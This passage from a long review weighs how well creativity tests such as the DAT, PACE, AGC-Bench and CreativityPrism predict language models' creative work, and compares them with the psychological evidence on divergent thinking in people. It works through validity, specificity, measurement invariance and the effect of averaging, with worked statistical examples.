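On a separate set of 718 short stories, AGC-Judge's scores correlated at 0.65 with human ratings and at 0.80 with an earlier GPT judge's scores. Human raters gave GPT-4's stories and human-written stories almost the same average rating. AGC-Judge rated GPT-4's stories 0.51 points higher than the human-written ones on a five-point scale, and the GPT judge rated them 0.83 points higher.

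On five other tasks, AGC-Judge gave models an average of 33.5 and people 22.1 on a scale from 10 to 50. Warning the judge about bias and telling it each answer's source cut the gap from 11.4 points to 7.4. Rewriting 50 answers in the opposite style, while keeping their ideas, changed the average scores by only about half a point. Style alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the gap. The models' answers may have contained better ideas or simply more detail.

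## Whether test scores predict creative work

For a creativity test to be valid, its scores must predict something outside the test, such as who writes good stories or comes up with useful inventions. Even perfect judging of the answers would not guarantee this. Psychologists have studied this link in people for more than fifty years and still disagree about how strong it is. Research on the link in language models began only recently.

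### The evidence from people

Schapiro and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, on divergent-thinking scores and self-reported creative achievement. One from 2008 found an average correlation of 0.22. *Divergent Thinking and Creative Achievement* (Said-Metwaly, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found 0.17. These correlations mean that test scores account for 3 to 5 per cent of the variation in achievement. If scores and achievement both follow bell curves, someone in the top half of test scores has a 55 to 57 per cent chance of being in the top half for achievement, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

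The Torrance tests seem to predict creative achievement better than other divergent-thinking tests do. Kim (2011), who defends the Torrance tests, gives the correlation as 0.33, so scores account for about 11 per cent of the variation in achievement.

The psychologist John Baer doubts this evidence. He notes in *How Divergent Thinking Tests Mislead Us* (Baer, 2011) that most of it comes from people who attended three Minneapolis schools in the late 1950s. Torrance tested them as pupils, and years later they reported their creative accomplishments and ambitions, partly by making lists. The tests also ask for lists, so people who like to write a lot could do well on both. Self-reports may also be inaccurate. When Baer and two colleagues asked ten-year-olds how creative they were in several areas, the answers did not match experts' ratings of what the children made.

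Baer prefers to compare test scores with ratings of actual work. He gave 50 eighth-graders an unusual-uses task and asked experts to rate their poems, stories, word problems and equations. Scores on the task correlated at 0.34 with the ratings of the stories and at less than 0.2 with the ratings of everything else. In another researcher's 2003 study of 109 people, none of six divergent-thinking subtests predicted performance on three creative tasks.

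*We Can Trust Creativity Tests*, published by the educators' association ASCD, argues in reply that Baer ignores the best evidence, long-term studies in which the tests predicted later achievement. It also questions his use of children's work as a yardstick, because children have unequal chances to develop their talents. Experts who judged Einstein or Maya Angelou on their childhood work would probably have overlooked their talent.

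Kim's defence relies on Jonathan Plucker's 1999 reanalysis of Torrance's data, in which divergent thinking explained about three times as much of the variation in achievement as IQ did. But the drawing test did not predict achievement; only the verbal test did. Baer argues in *Four (More) Arguments Against the Torrance Tests* (2011) that anyone who accepts this evidence for the verbal test must also accept it against the drawing test. Plucker had suggested that the two tests' results differed because the achievement checklists favoured people with verbal talent.

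Baer's studies are too small to settle the dispute, as he acknowledges. With 50 students, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so a true correlation of 0.2 would usually go undetected. His objection to self-reports is harder to answer, because collecting more of them would not remove the bias. Larger studies with expert ratings of real work would help.

### Why people and models need a common scale

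Comparing a model's score with a person's requires measurement invariance. A test has this property if respondents with the same level of a trait have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the formal condition:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here F is the probability distribution of the scores X, ξ is the trait and g is the group. In a simple version, each item on the test follows this equation:

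score = α + λ × trait + noise

The loading, λ, is how much an item's score changes with the trait, and the intercept, α, is the score at a trait level of zero. Suppose a scorer gives people 1 + trait for originality but gives models 2 + trait, because the models' answers are longer and the scorer rewards length. A person with a trait level of 3 and a model with a trait level of 2 would both score 4. The loadings are equal, so the test works equally well within each group, but comparing the two groups' averages would be misleading.

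Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, requires equal intercepts as well as equal loadings before researchers compare the average scores of people and models. For ratings in ordered steps, such as 1 to 5, the equivalent of equal intercepts is that answers move from one step to the next at the same trait levels in both groups.

Personality tests show how a model can get human-looking scores without having the trait being measured. Some items are reverse-scored, so agreeing with them lowers the total. Sühr and colleagues point out that a model that gives the same answer to every item can score near the middle of the scale, where human averages also tend to fall. Lin cites a study in which models agreed both that they were introverts and that they were extroverts.

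Researchers usually check invariance by giving several items to many members of each group and comparing the estimated loadings and intercepts. The Divergent Association Task (DAT) yields a single score, so it would have to be tested as part of a larger set of tasks. It is also unclear what a representative sample of models would be. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them built from a few originals, and that researchers have not agreed whether a model counts as one individual or as a population.

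A finding that GPT-4 outscored 72 per cent of people on the DAT is correct about the scores, but calling GPT-4 more creative than those people assumes that the test measures the same thing in language models as in people.

A test that fails this requirement could still predict which models do better creative work, but researchers need to check. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for humans. The scores were related to one another much as theory predicts, but they did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to use less sexist language in reference letters.

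### How Schapiro and colleagues tested the tests

Schapiro and colleagues made a similar check for creativity. They gave 55 models from ten developers the DAT, its conditional version (CDAT), PACE and 30 remote associates items. They scored the first three with three embedding systems and averaged the standardised results. They then compared the test scores with the models' results on seven benchmarks:

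| Benchmark | Task | Scoring | Correlation with MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, creative writing | Answer users' writing requests | Users' votes | 0.87 |
| EQ-Bench, creative writing | Respond to 32 writing prompts | Claude Sonnet | 0.77 |
| Mazur, creative writing | Write short stories with required elements | Several model judges | 0.47 |
| Hivemind | Answer open-ended questions repeatedly | Distance between answers | −0.59 |
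| NoveltyBench | Answer open-ended prompts repeatedly | Distinctness and quality | −0.32 |
| Kombine | Link and blend unrelated things | Embeddings and model judges | 0.61 |
| LiveIdeaBench | Propose a research idea from a keyword | Several model judges | 0.18 |

The researchers measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam of knowledge and reasoning. MMLU-Pro scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the Arena writing scores, so a test could predict the writing scores well even if it measured only general capability.

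They therefore calculated two figures for each test and benchmark. Validity is the correlation between the test scores and the benchmark scores. Specificity is the correlation that remains after removing what MMLU-Pro predicts about the benchmark. To calculate it, they fitted a straight line that predicts benchmark scores from MMLU-Pro scores, subtracted each model's predicted score from its actual one, and correlated the differences with the test scores. For example, a model with a predicted writing score of 1,400 and an actual score of 1,450 has a difference of 50. A test has high specificity if models that write better than their MMLU-Pro scores predict also tend to score higher on the test.

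### The limit on specificity

Schapiro and colleagues proved that a test's validity limits its specificity. Let v be the validity, R the correlation between the benchmark and capability, and a the correlation between the test and capability. The specificity s is then:

s = (v − aR) / √(1 − R²)

The three correlations cannot take any values at all, because two things that both closely track a third must also track each other to some extent. For given values of v and R, a must lie within √((1 − R²)(1 − v²)) of vR. Substituting its extreme values into the formula gives the limit:

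|s| ≤ v√(1 − R²) + |R|√(1 − v²)

A test with perfect validity (v = 1) for the Arena writing scores (R = 0.87) can have a specificity of at most about 0.49, because the second term is zero and the first is √(1 − 0.87²). To predict the scores perfectly, the test must also reproduce the large part of them that reflects capability.

The limit of 0.49 applies only to a perfectly valid test. For a test with a validity (v) of 0.49, the limit rises to 0.24 + 0.76 = 1. Such a test could track only the part of writing scores that is unrelated to capability, so it would be a weaker predictor but wholly specific. The DAT's validity on this benchmark is 0.49, so the theorem places no real limit on its specificity there.

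### What the four tests predicted

Each cell below gives validity, then specificity. An asterisk marks a correlation that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Benchmark | DAT | CDAT | PACE | Remote associates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena writing | 0.49*, 0.39* | 0.00, 0.01 | 0.71*, 0.41* | 0.62*, 0.15 |
| EQ-Bench writing | 0.76*, 0.53* | 0.04, 0.01 | 0.71*, 0.30 | 0.44*, 0.08 |
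| Mazur writing | 0.61*, 0.68* | 0.29, 0.39 | 0.76*, 0.52* | 0.51*, 0.28 |
| Hivemind | 0.30, −0.01 | 0.25, 0.31 | −0.05, 0.07 | −0.24, −0.12 |
| NoveltyBench | 0.06, 0.08 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.17 | −0.02, −0.01 |
| Kombine | 0.69*, 0.32 | −0.06, −0.26 | 0.70*, 0.22 | 0.58*, 0.14 |
| LiveIdeaBench | 0.23, 0.20 | 0.05, −0.04 | 0.44*, 0.28 | 0.23, 0.07 |

The DAT was the only test with significant validity and specificity on all three writing benchmarks, and Schapiro and colleagues call it the best predictor of creative writing. PACE had higher validity on two of the three, so someone who only wants to predict which model writes better might prefer it, but the DAT's predictions depend less on capability.

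That advantage also depends on the embeddings. With GloVe, which the standard DAT uses, the specificity was 0.29 for Arena, 0.31 for EQ-Bench and 0.55 for Mazur, and only the Mazur result was significant. With either of the other two embedding systems, the specificity was significant on all three benchmarks.

Remote associates scores predicted all three writing benchmarks and Kombine, but none of the four correlations was significant after the researchers controlled for general capability. On Arena writing, the correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.15, a drop too large to attribute to the smaller number of models with exam results. Schapiro and colleagues therefore say that the test mostly tracks general capability.

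The CDAT predicted nothing, perhaps because its score does not reflect how closely the words fit the cue once a model has passed the gate. Schapiro and colleagues also scored that fit separately. The fit score correlated at 0.50 with Arena writing and had a specificity of 0.33, both significant.

Three of the tests predicted Kombine scores, but none did so significantly after the researchers controlled for model capability. Only PACE significantly predicted performance on scientific ideas, and it too did not do so significantly after they controlled for capability.

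### High scores from repeated words

No test significantly predicted output diversity, even though the DAT asks for words that are as different as possible. The DAT scores each list separately, so a model can repeat the same good list without lowering its score. GPT-5.4, the top scorer, included "quasar" in all 40 of its lists even at a temperature of 2.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ranked fifth, wrote "justice" in every list at all three temperatures. Cohere's Command R+ ranked fourteenth but repeated itself far less. Its 40 lists at a temperature of 1 contained 351 different words out of a possible 400, while GPT-5.4's contained 98.

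Instruction tuning reduced variety across the five models compared earlier, and the drop was extreme in Llama 3.2 3B. Before tuning, this small model used 341 different words in 40 lists and had an average score of 82.0. Afterwards it used 13 and averaged 84.0, so an evaluator who looked only at the scores would see a slight improvement.

Schapiro and colleagues call the ability to produce one good answer "point creativity" and the ability to keep producing different ones "distributional creativity." They say a model with only one of these has "jagged creativity." The repeated words are clear evidence that a model can score high on the DAT without much diversity. The correlations are weaker evidence that the two abilities are unrelated across models, because with only 25 models, the DAT's correlation of 0.30 with Hivemind is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6.

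### How a test that random words can beat may still be useful

Schapiro and colleagues' greedy algorithm averaged 94.1 on the DAT. It picks a random noun from a list of about 42,000, then repeatedly adds the noun with the lowest average similarity to those already chosen. It beat the average model by 13 points and the average person by almost 16. The human average uses only GloVe, while the program and model averages combine three embedding systems, but the program's lead is too large for that difference to matter much.

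Validity is a correlation within a group, in this case language models. Neither this program nor the random noun generator described earlier can write a story, but neither is a language model, so their scores don't show whether the test predicts creative work among language models. Similarly, a bench vice would score higher than any climber on a test of grip strength, but grip strength might still help to predict who climbs well.

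DAT scores predict creative writing only while models achieve them in ways connected to writing. Schapiro and colleagues expect a general ability to make distant associations to carry over to creative work, but they don't expect this of a memorised list or a learned version of the greedy algorithm. If developers trained models to do well on the DAT, scores could rise without improvement in writing, and the correlation could disappear.

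A test that correlates with creative work across models can still be far off for individual models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 88.5 on the DAT, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 76.7. But Gemini's rating on Arena writing was 1,399, compared with 1,178 for Llama. Under the usual formula for such ratings, users would prefer Gemini's writing about 78 per cent of the time.

### Limits of the study

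Samples were small for several benchmarks. Only 21 models had Mazur writing scores and 20 had Kombine scores, and some of these lacked exam results. For scientific ideas, the researchers estimate that they could reliably detect only correlations of at least 0.56 to 0.58 after controlling for capability. They tested only instruction-tuned models, so the results may not apply to models without that training.

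The models are also not independent of one another, since 16 of them come from OpenAI. Lin warns that treating related observations as independent can make results look more significant than they are.

Controlling for MMLU-Pro also may not remove all the influence of general capability. A multiple-choice exam does not measure how well a model follows a long instruction or keeps a plot consistent, and those skills could explain some of the DAT's apparent specificity. Language models judged two of the three writing benchmarks, so the DAT may partly predict what model judges rate highly, although its specificity was also significant on Arena, where people vote.

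### Creativity tests and advertising ideas

Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, compared conventional tests with professional opinion in advertising. They work for Springboards.ai, which sells AI tools for advertising. They asked 678 people, most of them working in advertising and marketing, to choose between pairs of anonymous ideas for 100 brands. Sixteen models wrote the ideas, which were insights of under ten words, campaign ideas, or "wild ideas" that no traditional agency would dare to present.

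The researchers turned 11,012 comparisons into a rating for each model using the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rating of A − rating of B)))

DeepSeek Chat had the highest rating, 0.18, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest, −0.27. That gap means DeepSeek Chat has a 61 per cent chance of beating GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The same models then did four sets of tasks in the style of the Torrance tests, with GPT-4o scoring the answers. The rank correlations with the professionals' ratings were:

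| Task | Flexibility | Originality | Elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse or improve familiar things | – | 0.33 | – |
| Explore an imaginary situation | −0.08 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Write a short story | – | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Solve a practical problem | – | 0.32 | – |

The first task also had scores for fluency and flexibility, but nearly every model received the maximum of 5. OpenAI's o3 had the highest originality scores on the reuse, story and practical tasks, yet ranked near the middle with the professionals.

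These results give little support for using Torrance-style scores to choose a model for advertising. The scores may still be useful, since with 16 models a correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.7. The results also do not contradict the DAT's success with creative writing, because none of the four tasks asked for unrelated words.

Some of the mismatch may come from the judge, GPT-4o. When it compared the advertising ideas themselves, its rankings of the models correlated with the professionals' rankings at between 0.17 and 0.57, depending on the instructions and the type of idea. Since GPT-4o often disagrees with professionals about the advertisements, its judgments of uses for a bicycle inner tube are unlikely to predict their preferences.

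Models that gave more varied answers were again not necessarily rated higher. When Bhat and colleagues ran each prompt ten times, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave some of the most varied answers, but it was among the lower-ranked models for campaign ideas. An agency that wants many options might still prefer it to a model with a slightly higher rating.

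## Whether results hold from one domain to another

The Divergent Association Task is a better predictor of how well models write stories than of how well they propose research ideas. The test may suit writing better than science, or creativity in the two may be different abilities. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether people have one general creative ability or a separate one for each kind of work.

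### One ability or many?

*The Case for Domain Specificity of Creativity* (Baer, 1998) argues that creativity depends on the domain, which can mean a broad field such as mathematics or a single task such as writing poems. Most psychologists had long assumed that it rests on general skills or traits. Baer's main evidence comes from studies in which each person makes several things and experts rate them all. If people had a general creative ability, those who wrote the most creative stories would also tend to write the most creative equations.

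In Baer's 1991 study, 50 eighth-graders made four kinds of product. The six correlations between the ratings averaged 0.06, and three were negative. The average fell to −0.05 after he controlled for the students' scores on standardised tests. In a study of children's art, Mark Runco found an average correlation of 0.18 between three kinds of artwork.

One critic, Kogan, pointed out that all 50 students were in the top quarter academically, and that a narrow range of ability can hide a real correlation. Baer then tested a school's whole eighth grade, 128 students of mixed ability. The correlation between poems and stories was 0.19, slightly lower than the 0.23 in the first study. Unreliable ratings don't seem to explain such low correlations either, because the creativity ratings of nine-year-olds' stories correlated at 0.58 with the ratings of stories they wrote a year later.

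Training studies also suggest that creativity in one domain doesn't necessarily carry over to another. Baer taught 79 seventh-graders divergent-thinking skills related to poetry. They later wrote more creative poems than 78 matched students, but their stories were no more creative.

Much of the evidence for a general creative ability comes from questionnaires. College students who report creative achievements in one field tend to report them in others, with correlations from 0.17 to 0.76. Baer suspects that this is partly because people differ in what they count as an achievement. Someone who counts a school certificate for writing as a literary award will probably count a school certificate for science as a science award, and so will look creative in both fields.

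Plucker (1998), in *Beware of Simple Conclusions*, replied that most research supporting domain-specific creativity suffers from conceptual, methodological or logical oversights, and that the debate was far from settled. Kaufman, Glăveanu and Baer (2017), in *Creativity Across Different Domains*, write that the two sides have since moved closer. Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues write that some human abilities support many kinds of creative work, while others help with only one.

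### Four metrics in three domains

With language models, evaluators also need to know whether their metrics work outside the domain in which someone first tried them. Lu, Liu and colleagues tested four metrics on texts they had labelled creative or uncreative, in three domains:

- **Writing:** 150 plots by people counted as creative, and 150 by language models as uncreative.
- **Problem-solving:** 573 unconventional ways of using everyday objects to solve a problem counted as creative. Language models wrote the conventional solutions for comparison.
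- **Research ideas:** The introductions to 513 papers accepted by ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, counted as creative, and those to 513 rejected papers as uncreative.

The table gives the average for the creative texts, then for the uncreative ones. On the two measures of syntax, lower figures should mean more creativity.

| Metric | Writing | Problem-solving | Research ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
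| Creativity Index | 0.72, 0.53 | 0.76, 0.75 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 7.03, 7.36 | 13.98, 14.11 | 8.62, 8.50 |
| Compression ratio of syntax | 5.47, 6.03 | 6.16, 6.15 | 5.68, 5.66 |
| Texts with a common template | 77%, 97% | 39%, 32% | 55%, 63% |
| Model judge | 2.69, 2.02 | 3.02, 2.60 | 2.84, 2.85 |

No metric separated creative from uncreative work in every domain. The Creativity Index measures how much of a text's wording does not appear in a web corpus. If its scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen creative plot would outscore a randomly chosen uncreative one about 99 per cent of the time. The figure is about 53 per cent for problem-solving and no better than chance for research ideas. The model judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would be right about 76 per cent of the time on plots and 62 per cent on solutions, but it did not distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones.

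The researchers also compared summaries of the same films from three websites. The index averaged 0.72 for one site, 0.66 for another and 0.65 for the third, although the plots were the same. This supports their view that the index mainly measures wording.

They then tried to measure ideas directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the five most distinct concepts from each text, and the score was the average semantic distance between them. They scored samples of 30 creative and 30 uncreative texts per domain. In writing, the creative texts averaged 0.447 and the uncreative ones 0.421. Both sets of solutions averaged 0.402. In research, the uncreative set, made up of rejected papers, scored higher, at 0.435 against 0.420. The method compares a text's concepts only with each other, so a text full of varied but familiar ideas would score well.

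### What the labels stand for

The three datasets differ in more than their subject. Only the writing dataset compares human text with machine text, so the Creativity Index may have succeeded there by detecting machine prose. People wrote both groups of research papers. For problem-solving, Lu, Liu and colleagues rephrased all the solutions in a consistent style, which removed much of the difference in wording that the index could have detected.

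The results therefore do not show that the index measures creativity in writing but not in other domains. A fairer test would compare human-written stories that readers had rated as more or less creative. In Tutone and colleagues' study of stories, the index was almost unrelated to readers' creativity ratings.

Human checks only partly support the labels. Annotators chose the more creative text from 30 pairs in each dataset, and their choices matched the labels 73 per cent of the time. A metric that always agreed with these annotators would be marked wrong on about a quarter of the pairs. In a larger check on writing, people preferred the human plot in 88 of 100 pairs, so about one in eight plots labelled "uncreative" was judged more creative than its human counterpart.

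Conference acceptance is a weaker sign of creativity. Reviewers may accept a paper for its thorough experiments or strong results, and may reject an original idea because it was tested badly. Lu, Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by matching accepted and rejected papers on reviewers' scores for soundness and presentation, which left the contribution score as the main difference. But a paper can contribute a lot without being very novel, for example by releasing a useful dataset. The metrics were also computed only from the introductions, while the reviewers had read the whole papers.

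### Why the gap shrinks at longer lengths

The Creativity Index averages over a range of phrase lengths that the evaluator has to choose. With lengths of five to seven words, the human plots scored 0.19 higher than the model plots. When Lu, Liu and colleagues extended the range to eleven words, the human plots averaged 0.87 and the model plots 0.78, a gap of 0.09. They argue that this sensitivity casts doubt on how well the index discriminates.

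Most of the change is arithmetic. The published averages imply that at lengths of eight to eleven words, the share of unique words was about 0.98 in human plots and 0.97 in model plots. Adding four values close to 1 to the three informative ones multiplies the gap by roughly 3/7:

0.19 × 3/7 ≈ 0.08

The differences between texts within each set would shrink by about the same factor, so the order of the texts would hardly change, and the index could still separate the two sets almost as well. The choice of lengths matters more for comparing scores across studies, because a score of 0.78 is far above average for a model plot on the shorter range but only average on the longer one.

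### A judge that changes its verdict

A more serious problem is that the model judge's verdicts can change with the wording of the question. When Lu, Liu and colleagues asked whether a solution was unconventional instead of whether it was conventional, about 20 per cent of the verdicts contradicted the earlier ones.

Repeating the evaluation also changed the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet assessed 20 solutions three times each and was consistent on only eight (40 per cent). It was consistently right on about three. If each verdict was a choice between conventional and unconventional, coin tosses would agree all three times for 25 per cent of solutions on average. Twenty cases are too few for a precise estimate, but this consistency is poor given that someone might use a single verdict to decide which ideas to keep.

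Lu, Liu and colleagues also report accuracies close to guessing, but these depend on strict cut-offs. For example, they counted a plot as creative only if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Three of the 300 plots passed, all written by people, so accuracy was 51 per cent. A lower cut-off might have given much higher accuracy, since the judge's average scores for the two sets differed clearly.

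Training data may also have influenced the research results. Of five models tested as judges on a smaller set of papers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed most closely with the conference's decisions. But its training data ran to October 2024, months after the conference, so it may have included the list of accepted papers. Claude 3 Haiku, whose training data ended before the submission deadline, gave almost every paper the same score for contribution.

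### Novelty metrics that disagree about models

*CreativityPrism* compares models rather than individual texts. It tested 17 models, released between December 2023 and April 2025, on eight tasks in three domains. The divergent-thinking tasks were alternative uses, unrelated words and Torrance-style questions. Three other tasks involved creative writing, and the last two, which the paper calls logical reasoning, involved coding and mathematics.

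They sorted 17 metrics into quality, novelty and diversity, rescaled each to a range of 0 to 1, and averaged the results. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest overall score, with 0.75 for quality, 0.62 for novelty and 0.73 for diversity. Other models had less even profiles. OLMo2-7B, a small open model, ranked seventh for diversity but sixteenth for novelty, so its answers varied a good deal but stayed fairly close to familiar ones.

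The advantage of the largest models also depended on the domain. The seven frontier-scale models led the ten smaller open ones by 0.24 in logical reasoning and 0.18 in creative writing, but only 0.07 in divergent thinking. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, beat GPT-4.1 on the divergent thinking tasks. The researchers suggest this may be because developers train their models heavily on code, mathematics and writing but pay little attention to divergent thinking.

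They then calculated how similarly each pair of metrics ranked the models. Correlations averaged 0.49 for pairs from the same domain and 0.34 for pairs from different domains. Correlations were lowest for novelty metrics. For instance, surprise in short stories had a correlation of −0.25 with novelty in code.

The researchers attribute the disagreement between novelty metrics across tasks to their different reference sets. One metric compares a text with existing writing, another compares a mathematical solution with known human solutions, and a third rates how unusual a use for a bottle is. A model's output may be far from one reference set and close to another. Metrics for quality and diversity, which depend less on an outside reference, agreed more often across tasks.

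This explanation is plausible, but faulty metrics can produce the same pattern. The coding metric scores programs as more novel when they leave out techniques found in human solutions. A program that fails to solve the problem may use none of these techniques and so score as highly novel. *CreativityPrism* acknowledges this flaw, which could make weaker models look more novel and push the correlations below zero. The mathematics task avoids it by counting a solution as novel only if it is correct.

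The sample is also small, at 17 models, so a correlation of −0.25 is compatible with a true value from about −0.65 to 0.26. The researchers regard the weak correlations as a strength of their framework, because its metrics cover different kinds of novelty. They could be right, but their case would be more convincing if they measured code novelty only in programs that work.

### One factor across 83 models

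Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues present the strongest evidence for a general creative ability in language models. They screened 3,101 papers, found 497 creativity benchmarks and built AGC-Bench, released in July 2026, from a selection of them. Its main analysis covers 83 models and 67 datasets in six domains: brainstorming, problem-solving, science and technology, stories, figurative language, and humour. The method has four steps:

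1. Give each model up to 50 items from each dataset and score the answers with the dataset's original metric.
2. Standardise the scores, so that each dataset has the same average and spread across models.
3. Average each model's scores within each domain, which gives it six domain scores.
4. Use factor analysis to find out how few underlying scores could account for the correlations between domains.

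Models that did well in one domain usually did well in the others. The six standardised scores had a total variance of 6, of which the first factor accounted for 4.89, or 81.5 per cent. No other factor accounted for more than 0.47. If every pair of domains had the same correlation r, the first factor would account for 1 + 5r, so r would be about 0.78.

The factor does not depend on a single way of scoring. It explained 73.6 per cent of the variance when the researchers used only datasets scored by formula, and 85.5 per cent when they used only those scored by model judges. Leaving out stories, the largest domain, made almost no difference.

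Even with a strong general factor, some models do better in one domain than in others. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, but Kimi K2.5 came first in problem-solving without reaching the top five in any other domain.

### How much of the factor is general capability?

Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues compared the overall creativity score with several measures of capability. The score correlated 0.55 with a reasoning test in which models work out how strings of letters change in scrambled alphabets. The correlation was 0.62 with MMLU-Pro, the exam used in the previous section, and 0.77 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

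When the researchers removed the part of each domain score that the letter-string test predicted, the factor still explained 76.8 per cent of the remaining variance. They conclude that creativity is separable from reasoning. But the letter-string test is less strongly linked to creativity than the Intelligence Index is, so controlling for the index would be a stricter check.

The published figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose each pair of domains correlates at 0.78 and each domain correlates with the index at 0.65, somewhat less than the overall score does. The correlation left between two domains after controlling for the index would be:

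(0.78 − 0.65²) / (1 − 0.65²) ≈ 0.62

If six scores correlated at 0.62, their first factor would still explain about 68 per cent of their variance. On these assumptions, general capability accounts for part of the factor but far from all of it.

What remains may not all be creativity, because instruction following, level of detail and correct formatting could also affect scores in all six domains. Many of the datasets score answers by exact match or by overlap with a reference text, which rewards a correct or expected answer more than an original one.

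The researchers also offer evidence from a rating task that the score reflects more than capability. They asked models to rate 1,862 creative responses that people had already rated. Models with higher AGC-Bench scores agreed more closely with the human ratings. The correlation was 0.66, falling to 0.34 after controlling for reasoning and knowledge. This links the score to recognising creative work, which is a different skill from producing it.

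### Telling models to be creative

Scores on a creativity test should rise when models are told to be creative. Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues gave 18 models five tasks twice, once with instructions to be creative and once with instructions to be effective. They also tested ten models with reasoning mode on and off. They measured each effect as the average change in score divided by the standard deviation of the changes across models.

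Telling models to be creative had an effect size of 1.40, compared with 0.34 for turning reasoning on. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 92 per cent of models would score higher when told to be creative, and about 63 per cent would score higher with reasoning on. Nonsense answers do not explain the gain, since 99.4 per cent of the answers passed a validity check.

The researchers take this as evidence that the benchmark measures creativity instead of reasoning. But the experiment used a separate set of five tasks, scored on novelty and diversity using embeddings. An instruction to be creative is roughly an instruction to score well on these measures, while an instruction to be effective probably steers models towards ordinary answers. The result is weak evidence about the 67 datasets behind the general factor, many of which use quite different metrics.

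### People and models on the same tasks

Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues used the same five tasks to compare models with people: alternative uses, scientific ideas, design problems, completing a metaphor and writing a short story. After removing off-task entries, they had results for 201 people and 80 models.

They measured consistency across tasks with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when respondents rank in much the same order on every task. Alpha was 0.64 for models and 0.42 for people, a statistically significant difference. With five tasks, this implies an average correlation between tasks of about 0.26 for models and 0.13 for people. The correlation for people is similar to the low correlations Baer found between different kinds of work.

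The best person scored 0.12 standard deviations above the best model, Kimi K2, on five short tasks. That lead is narrow, and the human group had more chances to produce an exceptional score because it was two and a half times as large. The scores also don't measure usefulness, apart from a check that each answer was valid.

Model rankings on these tasks correlated at only 0.56 with rankings on the 67 datasets. Among the 80 models, Ministral 8B, a small open model, rose from 69th to 3rd, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14th to last. A general factor across the 67 datasets therefore did not guarantee similar results on new creativity tasks with a different scoring method.

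### How averaging turns weak links into strong ones

The apparent conflict between AGC-Bench's single factor and the weak correlations in *CreativityPrism* may arise because Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues averaged many datasets before comparing domains, and averaging can change a correlation greatly.

Suppose there are ten writing tasks and ten science tasks, all with a variance of 1, and that any two of the twenty tasks correlate at 0.3. For each model, add up its ten writing scores. The variance of this total is the sum of the ten separate variances and the 90 links between different tasks:

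10 × 1 + 90 × 0.3 = 37

The science total has the same variance. The covariance between the totals comes from the 100 pairs that match a writing task with a science task:

100 × 0.3 = 30

The correlation between the totals, and so between the averages, is 30/37, or about 0.81. Averaging tends to cancel out what is specific to each task and keep what all the tasks share. If the averages for six domains correlated with one another at 0.81, a single factor would explain about 84 per cent of the variance, slightly more than in AGC-Bench.

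AGC-Bench has about eleven datasets per domain so, again assuming equal correlations, its domain scores could correlate at 0.78 even if single datasets correlated at only about 0.24. The lower figure is close to the models' average correlation of 0.26 on the five tasks that people also did, and below the 0.34 in *CreativityPrism*. The studies' numbers are therefore compatible, although the researchers draw different conclusions.

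Averaging raises the correlation this much only if tasks in the same domain are no more alike than tasks in different domains. If tasks within a domain correlate at w and tasks from different domains at b, then averages of k tasks correlate at:

k × b / (1 + (k − 1) × w)

In *CreativityPrism*, the average correlation between tasks is 0.49 within domains and 0.34 between them. At those values, models' average scores on ten tasks in one domain would correlate at about 0.63 with their averages on ten tasks in another. For people, Baer found a correlation of 0.19 between poems and stories. If each student's poems and stories were as consistent as those of the nine-year-olds he retested (0.58), averages of ten poems and ten stories would correlate at only about 0.31, because averaging does not create a general ability where people have mostly separate ones.

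These figures suggest that creative performance is more general in models than in people, as Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues conclude. Part of the difference may come from the wider range of ability among the models, which raises correlations. Baer's students were in the same school year, while the models ranged from small open ones to the best available. Repeating the factor analysis on models of similar general capability would show how much of the difference remains.

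A judge that is too unreliable to choose between two ideas could still be good enough to rank models. Lu, Liu and colleagues' judge would pick the more creative of two solutions only about 62 per cent of the time. But if two models' answers differed by as much as those two sets of solutions, averaging its scores over 50 answers from each model would put the models in the right order about 99 per cent of the time, provided that the judge's errors were independent and did not favour either model.

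If two creative tasks correlate at 0.3 across models, the model that does better on one will also do better on the other about 60 per cent of the time. If two ten-task averages correlate at 0.81, the figure is about 80 per cent. An overall creativity score is a reasonable guide for someone who needs many kinds of creative work, but someone who only needs advertising slogans would learn more by testing the models on slogans.

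## Measures built for one task

Usefulness and novelty mean different things for stories, programs and proofs. A story should hold a reader's attention, a program should produce the right output, and a proof should be valid at every step. Critics judge a story's novelty against other fiction, while programmers judge a program's novelty against other solutions to the same problem. A general text metric such as the Creativity Index treats all three as strings of words, so it does not measure whether the program runs or the proof is valid.

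A measure built for one task can use that task's standards. A computer can apply the standards for code by running the program. A reader still has to judge fiction, but can answer narrower questions than "How creative is this?"

### Fourteen questions about a story

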